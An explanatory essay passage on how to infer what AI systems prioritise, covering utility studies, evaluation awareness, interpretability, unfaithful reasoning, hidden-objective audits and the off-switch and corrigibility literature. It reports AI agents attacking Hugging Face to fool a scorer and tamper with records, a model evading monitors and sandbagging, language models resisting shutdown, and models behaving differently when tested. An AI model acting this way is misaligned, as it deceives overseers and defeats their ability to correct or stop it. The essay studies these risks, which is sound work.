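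Inferring priorities from behaviour also requires assumptions about rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that people must share some of them, since they routinely agree about what others want and where others go wrong. Engineers who wrote a drone's route planner have a better basis for inferring its priorities because they know the planner, p, which rules out the perverse drone. A trained neural network may have no separate planner to consult. Looking inside the network might fill that gap, but it would provide evidence other than behaviour.

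### The stated preferences of language models

A language model can answer questions, so researchers can offer it thousands of choices that would never arise naturally. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or a group of AIs gaining citizenship in Japan. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, so that a model that favoured whichever option came first would appear indifferent. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so a program picked the pairs most likely to be informative.

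The team then gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and modelled the probability of choosing x over y as

F( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where F is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difference in average utility equals the square root in the denominator, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. As with the imperfect judge of clips, inconsistent answers help to show how far apart two outcomes are.

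Larger models' choices fitted this formula better. The largest models' preferences formed a cycle (preferring x to y, y to z and z to x) in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of options. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, they named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

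Some of the inferred values were disturbing. The team modelled the utility of N units of a good as a ln(N) + b, then calculated how many units of one good matched another. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o treated roughly ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life, and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also tended to assign lower utility to outcomes in which their values changed, though the team stresses that this doesn't show that they resist such changes.

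Later work supports the finding that models' preferences are coherent. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models on religions, animals, countries and policies, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of choices not used in the fitting. But in behavioural experiments, the preferences did not reliably turn into incentives. A model's consistent answers can therefore be a poor guide to what it will work for.

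The answers are also less stable than they first appeared. Mazeika's team had checked that the utilities stayed stable under translation, new option labels and unrelated text before the question. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task instead, having five models make choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. Across 50 outcomes, the broad order of the categories stayed the same, but rankings within categories changed considerably. The median shift in exchange rates was a factor of 2.47, enough to turn a rate of ten to one into about four to one or 25 to one.

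The logarithm in the curve helps explain why the exchange rates are so sensitive to small changes. If two goods have the same slope a, one unit of the first equals N units of the second when ln(N) = (b₁ − b₂)/a. Increasing the difference between the b values by only 0.9a multiplies N by about 2.5. The claim that a model ranks one group's lives above another's may therefore be sound even if the exact rate means very little.

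Trhlik's team also had the models compare 15 countries on six traits, including "vibes", beauty and life expectancy. In 76.7% of country-trait pairs, the country's rank differed significantly between at least two tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task and the small Llama-3.1-8B was the least. More capable models may therefore be more consistent within one setting but change more between settings, though five models are too few to be sure.

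An officer who relies on a model to compile her list needs to know what it prioritises while compiling the list, and a bare choice between kayaks and poverty rates is not a close substitute for that task. A model writing a video script may be speaking for the person who will read it out, while its own preferences stay the same. Trhlik and colleagues did not tell the models to adopt a persona, but the script does require the first person. This distinction would matter for describing the model's character, but it does not change what the officer needs to know.

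Some systems use a language model to turn a person's description of what she wants into numbers, and then act on those numbers. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether a single set of dollar values could reproduce such numbers. For example, if a model puts one offer $10 above a second and the second $5 above a third, it should put the first $15 above the third. The paper found that the judgments were not self-consistent, so a system that optimises them may pursue priorities that the person never had.

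### When the model recognises a test

Behavioural evidence is also weaker if the system can tell when it is being tested. In every test it recognises, a model that behaves well only during tests looks the same as one that always behaves well. The test is then a cue like the light over post A, except that the tester may not know how to remove it.

Suppose a model behaves well only when it recognises that it is being tested, and it recognises each test with probability r, independently of the others. It will pass n tests with probability rⁿ. If r is 0.5, it has about one chance in a thousand of passing ten tests, so ten passes are strong evidence that a model is not of this kind. If r is 0.99, it passes all ten about 90% of the time, so ten passes are almost no evidence. Running more tests helps only slowly unless they are also harder to recognise.

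Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning that, given one random example of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Models have advanced considerably since then, so the 2025 figure is a poor guide to how well current ones would do.

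The experiment measured only whether models recognise a test, not whether they behave differently in one. But if a model can recognise a test, testers can no longer assume that it will act the same way in real use. They can make tests resemble real use more closely, or sample real use itself. Sampling works well for common tasks such as answering customers' questions, but decisions to launch an interceptor may be too rare to provide a useful sample.

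## What explanations, internal inspection and audits show

### Three sources of opacity

If a system's behaviour cannot show what it prioritises, people have to examine other evidence, such as its code, its inner workings or the reasons it gives. Which of these helps depends on why the system is opaque. Burrell (2016), in *How the Machine "Thinks"*, distinguishes three causes. A company or government may keep the system secret to protect a product or to stop people from gaming the system. The people who use the system or are affected by its decisions may lack the expertise to read code. Or the model may combine so many inputs in so many ways that even its programmers cannot understand how it reaches a decision.

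Disclosure addresses secrecy, and where publication would help people cheat, a government can appoint an inspector who is bound to confidentiality. Education addresses a lack of expertise, as does an independent expert who works for the people affected. These remedies help little when even experts can't understand a learned model because of its scale and form. That problem requires a simpler model, or special tools to study a complicated one.

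Arguments about transparency often propose a remedy that doesn't address why a system is opaque. The algorithm that picked patients by their predicted cost was opaque to outsiders mainly because it was a commercial product, and once Obermeyer's team had its objective and data, they could work out what was wrong. The CoinRun agent's designers had written the game's reward and could print out every number in the network, but they still had to move the coin to find out that the agent had learned to run to the right. A rule that forced a contractor to hand over the screening system's code would help a navy find a badly chosen training objective, but it would not help much with a learned preference for fast contacts.

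### Models simple enough to read

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2019) argues that designers should use models people can read, and that these are often just as accurate as opaque ones. Its main example is predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. One model, learned from records of past defendants in Florida, is just a short list of rules. It predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool with a secret formula that can draw on more than 130 pieces of information. A defence lawyer can read the list in a minute, check that the clerk entered the right age, and object to the use of sex.

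A readable model can also help people find mistakes that accuracy scores don't show. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes models that were trained to predict which pneumonia patients would die and learned that asthma lowered the risk. The pattern was real, because doctors had sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. But a hospital that used the predictions to decide which patients to send home would have sent away people who badly needed treatment. Testing the models on more records of the same kind would not have revealed the problem, since those records contained the same pattern. In a readable model, a doctor could see the asthma term and have it removed.

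Rudin's case for interpretable models is strongest for tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or number of arrests. A single pixel or radar return means nothing by itself. Rudin describes image models that compare parts of a picture with known examples, but nobody has built a leading language model that a person could read like a list of rules. Reading a rule also does not show whether it is wise. A short formula for predicting medical costs would be clear but would still understate Black patients' needs.

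### Explanations after the fact

Most organisations that already own a complicated model keep it and add a second program to explain its decisions. Lundberg and Lee introduced one popular method, SHAP, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP runs the model on many altered versions of one case and gives each input a number meant to be its share of the score. It calculates these numbers by adding the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change each one makes.

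Suppose the screening system checks only whether a contact is fast and whether it is silent (broadcasts no identification). The middle column of the table shows this system's scores, and the right-hand column shows those of a rival system.

| Contact | System that looks for the combination | System that adds up the signs |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, broadcasting | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fast, broadcasting | 0.3 | 0.5 |
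| Slow, silent | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Fast, silent | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The officer asks why the first system gave a fast, silent contact a score of 0.8. Adding speed before silence raises the score from 0.1 to 0.3, and adding it after silence raises the score from 0.2 to 0.8. Those increases of 0.2 and 0.6 average 0.4, which is speed's share. Silence adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its share is 0.3. The two shares add up to 0.7, the difference between this contact's score and that of an unremarkable one.

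The rival system produces the same explanation, because speed always adds 0.4 to its score and silence always adds 0.3. But with a cut-off of 0.35, the first system lists only contacts that are both fast and silent, while the rival lists any contact that is fast or silent. An officer who read both explanations could not tell from them that the systems disagree about a slow fishing boat with a broken transmitter.

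This supports Rudin's general objection that an explanation matching the model in every case would be the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user does not know where. Heat maps that show which parts of an image mattered have a similar weakness. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and found that some methods still produced much the same map, so those maps could not have depended on what the network had learned.

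Someone can also design a model to produce misleading explanations. LIME and SHAP explain a model's decisions by querying it with artificially altered cases. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) exploited this by building a classifier that discriminated by race on real cases but detected the altered ones and used a harmless input for those. The explanations then pointed to the harmless input. A model that behaves well only in tests makes behavioural evidence misleading in the same way.

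An explanation is more useful if somebody can test it. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, worries about text that looks like an explanation but is tuned to win approval. His example is a software agent that merges two versions of a file and reports that it kept the newer one. That report could be a true account or a way to stop further questions. He proposes that agents state, for every important choice, what would have made them choose differently, such as "because the older one still referenced the removed endpoint". A dishonest agent can invent such a condition, but unlike a bare assertion, it gives a reviewer something to check.

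The officer could use this with her list. If the stated reason for an entry is that the contact was silent, an engineer can rerun the case with the transmitter on and see whether the entry disappears. This tests one reason for one decision and leaves the rest of the model unexplained. Lumbroso's evidence that such records are practical comes mostly from his own projects, which he presents as illustrations. Explanations also may not improve people's decisions. He cites a 2021 study in which they made people accept more advice, both good and bad.

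### Reading a network's internal states

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a trained network represent. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a vector. Successive layers of the network update this vector until the model can use it to predict the next token, so the vectors in the middle layers contain intermediate results.

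*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a tool for reading a model's internal vectors. The lens estimates how a small change to a vector in a middle layer would affect what the model goes on to write. For a single text, this effect is measured by the matrices of derivatives ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t), where h(ℓ, t) is the vector at layer ℓ and position t, and t′ is any position from t onwards. The researchers average these matrices over positions and over 1,000 texts to get a single matrix J for each layer. Averaging removes effects specific to how one text uses a concept and keeps the model's general tendency to put that concept into words. To read a new vector, they multiply it by J and apply the model's final step, which turns vectors into scores for tokens.

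The lens produces a ranked list of words that the vector inclines the model to write, now or later. When the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting deeply, it simply counted. But the lens also listed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to two models deliberately trained to misbehave. In a model trained to please biased graders, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". In one disposed to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". The team also sometimes found "fake" and "fictional" while a model was being evaluated, and removing those representations could bring out malicious tendencies that the model otherwise concealed. Testers whose model recognises their tests can therefore interfere with that recognition instead of building a more realistic test.

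These results are promising, but the people inspecting the two misbehaving models had a good idea of what to look for. A word such as "trick" is easy to interpret after the fact, but without that knowledge it might mean either that the model was planning a trick or that it suspected one.

The absence of a suspicious word is even weaker evidence. The basic lens finds only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. Most of what the model represents lies outside the part the lens can reach. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the part it can reach, the model still wrote fluently and drew many automatic inferences, although it struggled with more complex reasoning. A habit of scoring slow boats low might be equally automatic and never appear in the readout. Even a perfect list of concepts would not show how the system weighs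 them against each other. An engineer who saw "civilian" and "threat" in the readout would still not know how much harm to civilians the system would accept to avoid a threat.

### Reasoning written in words

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This chain of thought is much easier to read than the model's internal vectors, and it can contain a plan that the final answer leaves out. But it is useful as evidence of the model's priorities only if it includes what influenced the model.

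In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint pointing to one of the answers, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the team rewarded models in training for following hints that pointed to wrong answers. The models learned to follow the hints almost every time, but in most settings their reasoning mentioned the hints in fewer than 2% of cases.

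Both models are now old, and a model can easily use a hint without writing anything down. A model working through a long plan has more need of the text. The experiment therefore shows that a chain of thought's failure to mention an influence is poor evidence that the influence was absent, but it is less informative about whether a model could carry out a complicated scheme without leaving a trace.

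OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* of GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides coded reasoning in innocent-looking text, and suggests that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

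OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. But the company's fuller safety report, quoted at length in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*, also records a decline in its standard monitorability tests. The overview describes Astra as better aligned than Sol, partly because Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal tasks. If the flags came partly from reading the model's reasoning, though, the drop could reflect either better behaviour or less revealing reasoning.

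Developers influence how much a chain of thought reveals. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run information through the same layers repeatedly so that a model can do more work before it writes anything. Several safety experts told the magazine that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the design further until nobody could read their models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, called for an industry standard. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers had put their names to a 2025 paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents.

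### Auditing games

Each of these tools looks good in the examples its inventors choose. An auditing game is a harder test, in which one group gives a model a hidden aim and another group has to find it.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Language models often learn from a reward model, a program that scores their answers in place of a human judge. The researchers invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate. They trained a language model on made-up documents describing the biases, then rewarded it for exploiting some of them. It also exploited biases that the rewards had never covered, so it had picked up a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this aim.

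Four teams then had three days to investigate the model, knowing only that something about it might be worrying. Three teams could examine the model's internal numbers and training data, and all three identified the hidden objective. Their methods included searching the training data, tricking the model into revealing its objective, and using a sparse autoencoder, an interpretability tool that breaks a network's activity down into recognisable concepts. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, as an ordinary customer would, and it failed to identify the objective.

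A regulator would have good reason to ask for full access, but this result doesn't prove that auditors need it. Only one team worked without access, and it may have failed because it had less skill or worse luck. The other three teams also had an advantage that auditors of a real system might lack. Some of the training documents described the biases that the model was exploiting, so a team that searched the data could find the answer in plain English.

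Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, turned the game into a benchmark. They trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, using either documents that described the behaviour or conversations that demonstrated it. They then used either a milder or a stronger method to train each version not to confess, which produced 56 models in total. The auditor was another AI, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and use one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

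| Auditor's equipment | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| A tool that has the model continue raw text | about 35% |
| The same tool, with a second AI writing many varied openings | 58.0% |
| Steering the model's internal states towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools needed no access to the model's internals. Tools that did helped mainly with models that had learned from descriptions and received the milder training against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from demonstrations. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could find good evidence in a separate test and still fail to help the auditor, which sometimes hardly used the tool or could not tell its evidence from noise. A stronger auditor might do better, so the low scores partly reflect Haiku's limits as an auditor.

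The results depended heavily on how a model had acquired its behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on descriptions, even after the stronger training against confession. On models trained on demonstrations, its advantage was modest and largely disappeared after the stronger training. This makes it harder to generalise from the 2025 game, because its model had learned about the biases from documents, and priorities that arise by accident seldom come with a written description.

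The most important difference from real audits is that the organisers had planted one objective and could tell the teams whether they had found it. An auditor of the screening system would not know whether it had a hidden priority, whether it had several, or whether the best of her ten guesses was right. A clean result is also less reassuring than it may seem. If one system in five has a hidden aim, and an audit finds such aims 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean audit lowers the chance that a system has a hidden aim only from 20% to about 10%. The 58% figure comes from planted aims, so nobody knows the detection rate for deployed systems.

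### What investigators learned about the Hugging Face agents

An incident in July 2026 gave investigators a chance to study aims that nobody had planted. OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. The first public explanation was that they were cheating. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave the common reading that the system thought the answer key might be on Hugging Face's servers.

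OpenAI then let two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other. It concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the program that scored their work operated, so that they could fool it. Platformer acknowledged that this corrected its earlier account of the agents' motive.

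The revised explanation accounts for behaviour that would otherwise be puzzling. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They soon found another way to produce the required answer, but they kept working after that. According to METR, they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer, and OpenAI had set up no such check. Someone who saw only their actions might have concluded that they wanted more than a passing score. Their written reasoning revealed the mistaken belief, which explains why they would keep working even if they wanted only to pass.

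The investigators looked most closely at 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives, and 97 showed an interest in the scorer while 89 showed an interest in solutions or other agents' records. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for around 60%, and finding solutions or records was the main motive for roughly 30%. An AI model sorted the motives, and the investigators had no time to check its work carefully. They also thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The evidence therefore supports the claim that most of these agents cared about the scorer well, but it gives much weaker support for the exact split between main motives.

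The agents often wrote that what they were doing was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but no agent tried to. At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, but the agents seemed uninterested in altering their chains of thought, so their reasoning may have been fairly candid.

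About 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified actions. These all appeared to be small tests, but subtler tampering might have escaped notice. The transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days, even with about $400,000 in computing credits, so the reviewers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol. That model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but is not confident that it would have caught any.

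The investigators also couldn't test how the model behind most of the agents would behave in different circumstances, because OpenAI had shut it down. They could only read what it had written. This makes it harder to explain one of the report's most striking findings, that agents sometimes sacrificed their own chances of success to help the others. The agents might have valued the group. They might also have treated requests from other agents as instructions, and one researcher told METR that the agents' training had included cooperation with other agents. The two explanations predict different behavior when an agent works alone or when other agents ask it to stop.

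The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done worse things in other conditions. METR considers both appropriate subjects for an investigation and, according to The Decoder, thinks a full one could take weeks or months. The records were good enough to refute a popular explanation of what the agents were trying to achieve, but they could not show why the agents had developed the goal they did.

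### Whether machines face a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that refusing to use opaque systems for serious decisions, because even the best available methods leave this much uncertain, would hold machines to a standard that no person meets. People accept a judge's explanation of what she believed and what she was trying to achieve, without asking for an account of her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues argue that it would be fair to ask machines for the same kind of explanation.

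Even those reasons may be unreliable. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but no one gave its position as a reason, and when asked, almost all denied that it had influenced them. The study resembles Chen's experiment with hints, but with people instead of models. Human priorities can stay hidden in real institutions too. Lumbroso cites a study of Virginia courts in which judges departed from identical risk scores in ways that followed a racial pattern. The judges did not have to record their reasons in a form others could assess, and the pattern became visible only when economists analysed many cases together.

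London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that carefully proving a system is accurate in its intended use matters more than explaining how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for mood disorders without fully understanding why it works. They rely on these drugs because trials show that they help, while plausible theories have often supported treatments that did not. If an opaque system reads X-rays better than a transparent one, insisting on the transparent one would lead to more deaths.

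This argument is persuasive where a trial is possible and the conditions of use stay close to those of the trial, as with aspirin. The pneumonia models, by contrast, were accurate on past patients but would have become dangerous once doctors acted on their predictions. A military screening system faces opponents who try to look harmless, and its operators may never learn whether a contact they intercepted was hostile. They therefore have to infer how accurate the system is in wartime, and knowing what it relies on is part of the evidence.

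People's opacity is also easier to live with than a machine's. A patient can't see into her surgeon's mind, but she still knows a good deal about it because they share motives such as fear, pride and the wish not to hurt anyone. Armstrong and Mindermann think people need similar shared assumptions to infer preferences from behaviour at all. People have no comparable basis for guessing what a trained network is aiming at, which is why an aim as odd as running to the right can surprise the network's own designers.

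A surgeon can also be questioned, and faces consequences if her answers are false. This difference has weakened the most, because language models can answer questions too. An engineer can also give a model the same case a thousand times with one detail changed, which is more repetition than a person would tolerate. But Nisbett and Wilson's study of shoppers and Chen's study of models both show that answers need to be checked against behaviour.

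The remaining difference is that people's errors vary more than those of identical systems. Suppose three officers each have a 10% chance of missing a certain kind of boat, for unrelated reasons. All three will miss it about once in a thousand times. If three copies of a system have the same 10% chance because of a shared blind spot, all three will miss it one time in ten, and so will every other copy in the fleet. Real officers share training and prejudices, so their errors are never fully independent, as the Virginia sentences suggest. An organisation can also buy systems from different makers, though these may share much of their training data. An advantage of copies is that one correction repairs them all, but only after somebody has found the fault.

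## When a human veto improves a machine's decision

When nobody can be sure what a system is prioritising, a human veto can guard against its mistakes, but it can also block actions that should have gone ahead. Whether the veto improves decisions overall depends on how often the machine is wrong, how often the person is wrong, and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### The off-switch game

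Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model the problem as a game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, where U is negative if the action would harm her. She can tell whether U is positive, but she can't write down everything she cares about, so the robot has only a probability distribution for U. Its goal is to get the best result for her. It moves first and has three options:

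- It can act at once and bypass her, for example by disabling its off switch. This yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. She then either allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

A robot that does not wait can expect at best max(E[U], 0), the larger of zero and the average value of acting. A rational human allows the action only if U is positive, so waiting yields E[max(U, 0)]. The advantage of deferring to her is therefore

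E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This advantage is never negative. max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. If the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U, the advantage is greater than zero.

The result depends on the robot treating the human's choice as evidence about U. If switch-offs happened at random, waiting would yield a mixture of U and 0, which on average is never better than the larger of the two. A robot that is certain of U has nothing to learn from the human, so it gains nothing by waiting for a rational one and loses by waiting for one who makes mistakes. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

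### Mistakes and delay

Suppose acting gains 10 if it is right and loses 10 if it is wrong, while standing down yields 0. If the machine is right with probability p, acting is worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

Now suppose the human errs with probability e, whether by vetoing a right action or by allowing a wrong one. Deferring to her is worth

10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10p − 10e

When p is at least one half, acting is at least as good as standing down, so deferring has to beat acting. It does so when 10p − 10e > 20p − 10, which simplifies to

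e < 1 − p

The veto helps exactly when the human's error rate, e, is lower than the machine's, 1 − p. Waiting for the human may also do harm, d, because the target moves or the patient gets worse. If a wrong decision is 10 units worse than a right one, the condition becomes e < 1 − p − d/10.

| Machine's chance of being right | Value of acting | Value of deferring if the human errs 10% of the time | Break-even error rate | Break-even if waiting costs 1 |
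|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 8.5 | 0.05 | None |

When p is 0.95, even a perfect human adds only 0.5 per decision, so waiting for her isn't worthwhile if the delay reduces the decision's value by more than that. Experiments are needed to measure how often people err in practice.

Whether a human veto helps depends on how much a wrong action loses and which mistakes the human makes. If a wrong action loses 100 instead of 10, a human checking the 95% machine can err about 34% of the time and still improve its results. The machine takes 19 right actions for every wrong one, so wrongful vetoes cause most of the losses from human error. With the original stakes, a reviewer who misses half of the wrong actions but vetoes only 1% of the right ones improves the results, while one who catches every wrong action but vetoes 6% of the right ones makes them worse.

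Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people err less when more is at stake, and that the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic. It solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

### The machine's own estimate

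The p in these calculations is the machine's own estimate. Suppose it puts p at 0.95 but is right only 60% of the time, and the human errs 10% of the time. The machine calculates that ignoring her gains 0.5 per decision, but doing so actually loses 3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident system will be hard to correct. They also show that making the system very uncertain about everything doesn't solve this, because a system with too little confidence is of little use. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

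A wrong objective causes a deeper error, because the machine may be confident about the wrong thing. With more data, the algorithm that picked patients by predicted cost would have become more confident but no better at judging who was ill. Similarly, a screening system that has learned to select for speed can report near certainty that a fast contact belongs on the list. If the officer could tell that the system was selecting for speed, she would discount its confidence. Opacity keeps her from knowing this, so it undermines the calculation that would justify ignoring her.

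Somebody else can sometimes estimate p, for example by comparing a system's readings of X-rays with later diagnoses. But the machine's stated confidence should carry little weight where nobody can check outcomes or conditions keep changing.

### When the reward is wrong

The off-switch game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework in which a robot serves a human whose reward it has to infer. The game assumes that the robot gives some probability to the human's true reward. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when that assumption fails.

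Carey's machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The machine learns about θ from her orders. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer made a sign error, in which case the machine calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. The result is either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so the machine chooses the risky action. It is still uncertain about θ, but no order from the human can change its choice. The error and a θ of 1 coincide 5% of the time, and each time the human loses 50. Her average loss from these cases is 2.5 per game, more than she can gain in all the other cases together.

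A shutdown order doesn't help, because the faulty machine has no incentive to obey it. The human does better if engineers hard-code the machine to obey. She can then order the safe action and shut the machine down if it starts on the risky one. This earns 1 from a working machine and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if a faulty machine can avoid the situation in which the order takes effect, the original problem returns. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a system that has no incentive to remove the module even when much of the system's other code is wrong.

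Carey invented the 10% error rate, so the example doesn't show how likely such failures are. It does show that uncertainty makes a machine defer only if it considers some possibility in which deferring is the better choice. Training can cause the same problem without a programmer's mistake, since a system with a misgeneralised goal may be uncertain about many things but not about that goal.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) defends the idea behind the off-switch game against a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. According to the theorem, under six assumptions, an agent that expects to do better with its shutdown button unpressed will reliably try to prevent it from being pressed. Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out the human's request. An urgent request to stop is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, so an agent with some concern for human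 preferences has a reason to comply. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when he asks.

This is a good reply to the claim that capable machines would generally resist shutdown in a catastrophe. It is less effective against Carey's case of a faulty machine, which can interpret a person's order perfectly and still calculate that disobeying is better for that person. An off switch is mainly for cases where the system is already wrong about what people want.

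Thorstad also discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems, then warned them that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Instructing the models to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. The task involved no serious harm, and much of the resistance may have come from conflicting instructions. But an operator in an emergency may not have time to find the wording that works.

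A machine can also obey a veto but infer the wrong reason for it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when an action is best under two different goals, a machine that sees a human choose it may never become certain which goal she has, even if she is perfectly rational. An officer might veto an attack on a fishing boat to protect its crew, but the veto would also make sense if she were saving missiles. A system that assumed she was saving missiles could propose attacking the boat again as soon as new ones arrived.

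### Corrigibility

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes AI systems that would accept correction even when their goals were wrong. It calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, although most goals would give it a reason to resist. A corrigible system should let its creators alter it or turn it off, and should not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and any new systems it builds should be corrigible too.

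To make the problem manageable, Soares and colleagues studied an agent with a shutdown button and set five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down when somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the pressing.
3. It has no incentive to cause the pressing.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. It otherwise pursues its normal goal.

The simplest design rewards the agent for its normal work if nobody presses the shutdown button, and for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the expected reward for working is 10. If the reward for shutting down is 4, the agent gains by keeping people from pressing the button. If it is 15, the agent gains by getting someone to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. A shutdown reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives, but only until the expected reward for working changes.

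A penalty for deception doesn't solve the problem either. The agent would still benefit from misleading its programmers, so it would have a reason to look for methods the penalty's definition didn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They would rather build a system that never has an incentive to deceive.

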